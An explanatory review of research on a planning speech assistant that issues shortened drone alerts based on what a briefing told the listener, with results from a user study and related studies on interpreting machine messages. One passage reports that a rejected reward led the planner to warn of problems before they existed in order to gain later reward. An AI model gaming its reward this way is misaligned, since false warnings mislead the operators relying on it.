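The screen shows 24 numbers, six for each drone: battery, altitude, wind speed, rotor status, distance and no-fly-zone status. A scene runs for seven frames of 2.25 seconds, and the numbers change with every frame. In each scene three or four readings become critical, and the participant has to click on each one. Nothing flashes or changes colour, so the participant must either notice the number or understand the voice assistant.

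Before each scene, the participant gets a briefing on some of the problems to come. The briefings covered 26 of 35 problems in ten scenes and 10 of 35 in the other ten.

An alert that names both the drone and the reading takes three frames. One that names only the drone or only the reading takes two, and a beep takes one. No alert can start while another is playing. The baseline assistant names problems in full, in the order they arise, and beeps if it has too little time left for another full alert. The other assistant follows a plan that accounts for the briefing.

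### How the planner chooses

Das, Duff and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Ahead with RSA*, designed the planner as an extension of the Rational Speech Act model. It first estimates how an alert u will divide the listener's attention among the readings, then how that will change what the listener believes:

attention to reading p = L(p | u) ∝ S0(u | p) × P(p)

new belief = attention + (1 − attention) × old belief

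P(p) reflects what the listener already expects, and "belief" is the probability they give to a reading's true value. The planner adds up these beliefs for all critical readings across all seven frames. It compares every series of alerts that fits into the scene and picks the one with the highest total. This total works like a recovery score counted again in every frame, so it rewards early alerts.

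The formula has no penalty for length. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Das, Duff and colleagues (2025) explain that rewards vary so much between scenes that a fixed penalty would be hard to set. Long alerts are a disadvantage only because they delay other alerts or leave no time for them.

The appendix also describes a reward the researchers rejected, which counted only the change in belief. With that reward, the planner warned of problems before they existed to gain more reward later, which the researchers judged untruthful. The reward they kept also produced early warnings in some simulated scenes, but the 2026 paper presents these as a strength. In the user study, only one of the planner's 49 spoken alerts started before the problems it referred to.

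### One scene, seven frames

In this scene from the user study, the briefing covered every problem except drone 3's distance.

| Frame | New problem | Planner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drone 1 battery | "Battery" | "Drone 1 battery" |
| 2 | Drone 3 wind speed | (still speaking) | (still speaking) |
| 3 | Drone 3 distance | "Drone 3 distance" | (still speaking) |
| 4 | Drone 4 altitude | (still speaking) | "Drone 3 wind speed" |
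| 5 | – | (still speaking) | (still speaking) |
| 6 | – | "Altitude" | (still speaking) |
| 7 | – | (still speaking) | Beep |

Both assistants use all seven frames. The planner mentions three problems, including the one the listener doesn't expect. The baseline mentions two, and the listener already knew about both.

Some invented numbers show why "battery" is enough here. Suppose the listener's belief about drone 1's battery is 0.8 before the alert, and the word "battery" directs 0.85 of their attention to that reading. Their belief rises to 0.97. Naming the drone would raise it to 1, which adds 0.03 in each of the seven frames, or 0.21 in total. But the longer alert would delay the warning about drone 3's distance by one frame. If that warning raises the listener's belief from 0.1 to 1, the delay loses 0.9. The longer alert would also leave too little time for "altitude" at the end.

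If the briefing didn't mention the battery, the planner would use the full alert instead. The listener's belief would start at, say, 0.1, and "battery" would divide their attention equally among four drones, raising their belief only to 0.325. Naming the drone would then add 0.675 per frame, or about 4.7 over the scene, which is far more than the loss from the delay.

This differs from a per-word penalty, which would shorten the alert whether or not there was anything else to say. If the battery were the only problem in the scene, the planner would name the drone even for the well-informed listener, because the extra 0.21 would take nothing away from other alerts.

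### What the simulations predicted

Das, Duff and colleagues first tested the planner in 800 simulated scenes. They compared it with three simpler versions: one that didn't plan ahead, one that didn't model the listener's beliefs, and one that did neither. The full version earned the highest reward, and its gains were largest when there were many problems or they came close together. In one scene much like the example, it scored 19.08, against 13.74 for the simplest version.

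Modelling the listener's beliefs helped most when the simulated listener already knew about most of the problems. But simulated listeners interpreted every alert exactly as the planner assumed, whereas real people might forget the briefing, miss a word or think a missing drone number was a mistake.

### People gained most when they knew least

Das, Demberg and Feit recruited 120 people online and kept 114 after planned exclusions. Of these, 58 worked with the planner and 56 with the baseline, and no participant knew a second assistant existed. Everyone had the same 20 scenes in a random order. The researchers had registered their predictions and main analyses beforehand.

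| | Planner (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 85.8 | 78.5 |
| Problems caught, few briefed | 86.0 | 74.5 |
| Problems caught, most briefed | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| Unbriefed problems the assistant announced | 94.1 | 38.3 |
| Briefed problems the assistant announced | 55.4 | 75.0 |
| Problems starting in frames 4–5 that people caught | 89.5 | 47.3 |

With the planner, people caught more problems. They were also better at telling critical readings from normal ones, so they weren't just clicking more freely. The gain was 11.5 points when the briefing had covered few problems, but only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it had covered most of them. People also typically responded about half a second sooner with the planner when few problems had been briefed, but there was almost no difference when most had been.

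The researchers had predicted that a fuller briefing would help people more with the planner than with the baseline. Instead, people with the baseline caught 7.9 points more when the briefing was fuller, while people with the planner did equally well with either briefing.

The alert schedules suggest why. In seven of the ten scenes with sparse briefings, the planner gave two full spoken alerts, the same number as the baseline. Since it shortened nothing in those seven scenes, its advantage there came from which problems it announced or when it announced them. The planner's advantage was clearest in the sparsely briefed scenes, where it shortened its alerts least. Across all ten, 17 of its 23 spoken alerts were full, whereas 15 of 26 were short in the well-briefed scenes.

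Brevity may still have helped. In the other three sparsely briefed scenes, short alerts made room for a third message, and in the well-briefed scenes, people might have missed more problems without short alerts. But Das, Demberg and Feit acknowledge that selection, timing and wording changed together, so the study can't isolate the effect of brevity. A useful comparison would be with an assistant that gives only full alerts but starts with the problems the briefing left out.

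The conflict with the simulations is less direct than it seems, because the simulations compared versions of the planner by the planner's own reward, while the user study counted clicks and used a simpler baseline that announced problems in order of onset. A well-briefed person can also catch a problem without an alert by remembering to watch the right number, which leaves the assistant less to add. The two briefing levels also used different scenes, which may explain some of the difference in results.

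### How well people understood short alerts

After a short alert, people's first click was right 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 29.0 per cent expected from choosing at random among the readings that fitted the words.

That gap doesn't measure how well people used the briefing, because they could also see the numbers. After hearing "battery low", a person could check four battery readings and click on the one that was too low. The briefing still contributed. Before each scene, participants had marked every reading "no", "maybe" or "yes" to show whether they expected a problem there. Among the readings that fitted an alert, each step up this scale raised the odds of the first click by 58 per cent, after allowing for the number displayed.

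By the end of a scene, people had resolved 95.3 per cent of the planner's short alerts and 97.9 per cent of its full ones. These figures include alerts about problems that people had already clicked on. The difference was clearer in the registered analysis, which excluded those alerts. There, the odds of an alert being resolved were about 3.5 times as high for full alerts as for short ones.

A short alert also counted as resolved if the person clicked on any one of the problems it could refer to. On a stricter measure that counts each problem separately, people caught 97.3 per cent of the problems named in full and 88.8 per cent of those covered by a short alert that fitted only one problem. When a short alert fitted two problems, people caught both 70 per cent of the time, so one short alert could sometimes replace two.

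Short alerts took 1,697 milliseconds to speak on average, and full ones took 2,845. After a short alert ended, people needed about 620 milliseconds longer to work out what it meant and find the right reading than they did after a full one. Because short alerts took so much less time to speak, people still found the reading about 520 milliseconds sooner, measured from the start of the alert.

However, the planner mostly used short alerts for problems people already expected, which they would find faster whatever the wording. The full alerts alone provide some evidence for this. People answered the baseline's full alerts faster than the planner's, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the briefing had covered the problem. The registered analysis of response pace found no reliable difference between the planner's short and full alerts. So short alerts didn't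 slow people down, but it is less certain that the wording made them faster.

### Acting without remembering

The researchers also expected the planner to give people a more accurate picture of what had happened. After each scene, participants again marked which readings had been critical, and overall their answers were no more accurate with the planner than with the baseline. One participant reported forgetting each problem as the next one came up, and another found the task too demanding to memorize anything. People may have held the right belief only long enough to click, or may never have put together a picture of the whole scene.

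The planner is designed to make people's beliefs accurate, but the clear improvement was in their actions. This difference affects which listener score to choose. For a warning that expires in seconds, the action probably matters most. An operator who has to hand over to a colleague or explain a decision also needs to remember the information.

People rated the planner helpful in 92.9 per cent of scenes and the baseline in 83.8 per cent. They did not find the planner more demanding or frustrating, although opinions varied on what it left out. One participant enjoyed working out the answers, while another wrote that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down". In the final questionnaire, people with the planner agreed more strongly that the assistant had told them what they needed to know, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

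### When the speaker is ChatGPT

An earlier experiment gave reason to doubt that people would infer what a machine leaves out. In *Capable but not cooperative?* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2024), 40 people interpreted one-word messages that they believed ChatGPT had written.

In a typical trial, the screen showed a red square, a red circle and a third object, and the message was "red". Participants knew that the speaker could also have sent "circle" but had no message for "square". A cooperative speaker who meant the circle would have sent "circle", so the square is the better guess. Participants divided 100 points among the three objects according to how likely they thought the speaker was to mean each one. Eight of the 24 trials required this kind of reasoning.

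On those trials, the intended object received an average of 60.4 points. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, an earlier study by the same researchers, reported averages of 70.8 when people thought the message came from an adult and 56.8 when they thought it came from a four-year-old. Someone who took "red" literally would give the intended object about 50. Yet when Mayn and colleagues explained the reasoning and asked whether ChatGPT was capable of it, participants gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 5. They may have thought that ChatGPT could choose its words helpfully but doubted that it would.

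The comparison is weaker than one from a single randomised experiment, because the adult and child results came from a separate study with different participants. Some people may also not have followed the reasoning themselves. Only 11 of the 40 explained their choice by pointing to the message the speaker hadn't sent, and even with an adult speaker, 17 of 40 did. The cover story used ChatGPT 3.5, and most participants had little experience with it, so people's expectations may have changed since.

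Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, did randomise the supposed speaker. Their 59 participants read short dialogues in Chinese. In one, the reply to someone who had eaten fried chicken all day was "You ate so healthily!" The 29 people who thought an AI companion had written the replies labelled them ironic 634 times and misunderstandings 455 times. For the 30 who thought a person had written them, the counts were 842 and 177. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) offers the explanation that a mistake more easily accounts for an odd remark if the speaker may not know something. A missing drone number might look like a mistake for the same reason.

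The drone study avoided some of these difficulties. In its cover story, mission control had given the participant and the assistant the same briefing, so people had a reason to expect messages that relied on it. The inference was also easier, because understanding "battery low" requires only the briefing and a look at the screen, while the ChatGPT game requires thinking about a message that nobody sent. People didn't need an unusually high opinion of the assistant either, since their ratings of its competence and trustworthiness did not differ reliably from those of the baseline.

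### When the assistant guesses wrong

The planner also had accurate information about its listeners, because the briefing determined what they knew. The researchers fixed the alerts for each scene in advance instead of adapting them to each person. Listeners sometimes forgot the briefing, but their answers before the scene showed that they remembered it in 88.0 per cent of trials when it covered most problems and in 93.6 per cent when it covered few.

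An assistant in ordinary use would have to estimate what its user knows and would sometimes be wrong. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) reports how people respond when omissions mislead them. In a block-building game, one speaker left out a colour or number only when the builder could infer it from the previous step. The other left out details even when that inference was wrong, as it was in 8 of 12 incomplete instructions. People were less confident following the second speaker's incomplete instructions than the first's, but they were more confident in complete instructions from either speaker. An alerting assistant that often misjudged its user could likewise lose the benefit of short alerts, because people would stop to check even the clear ones.
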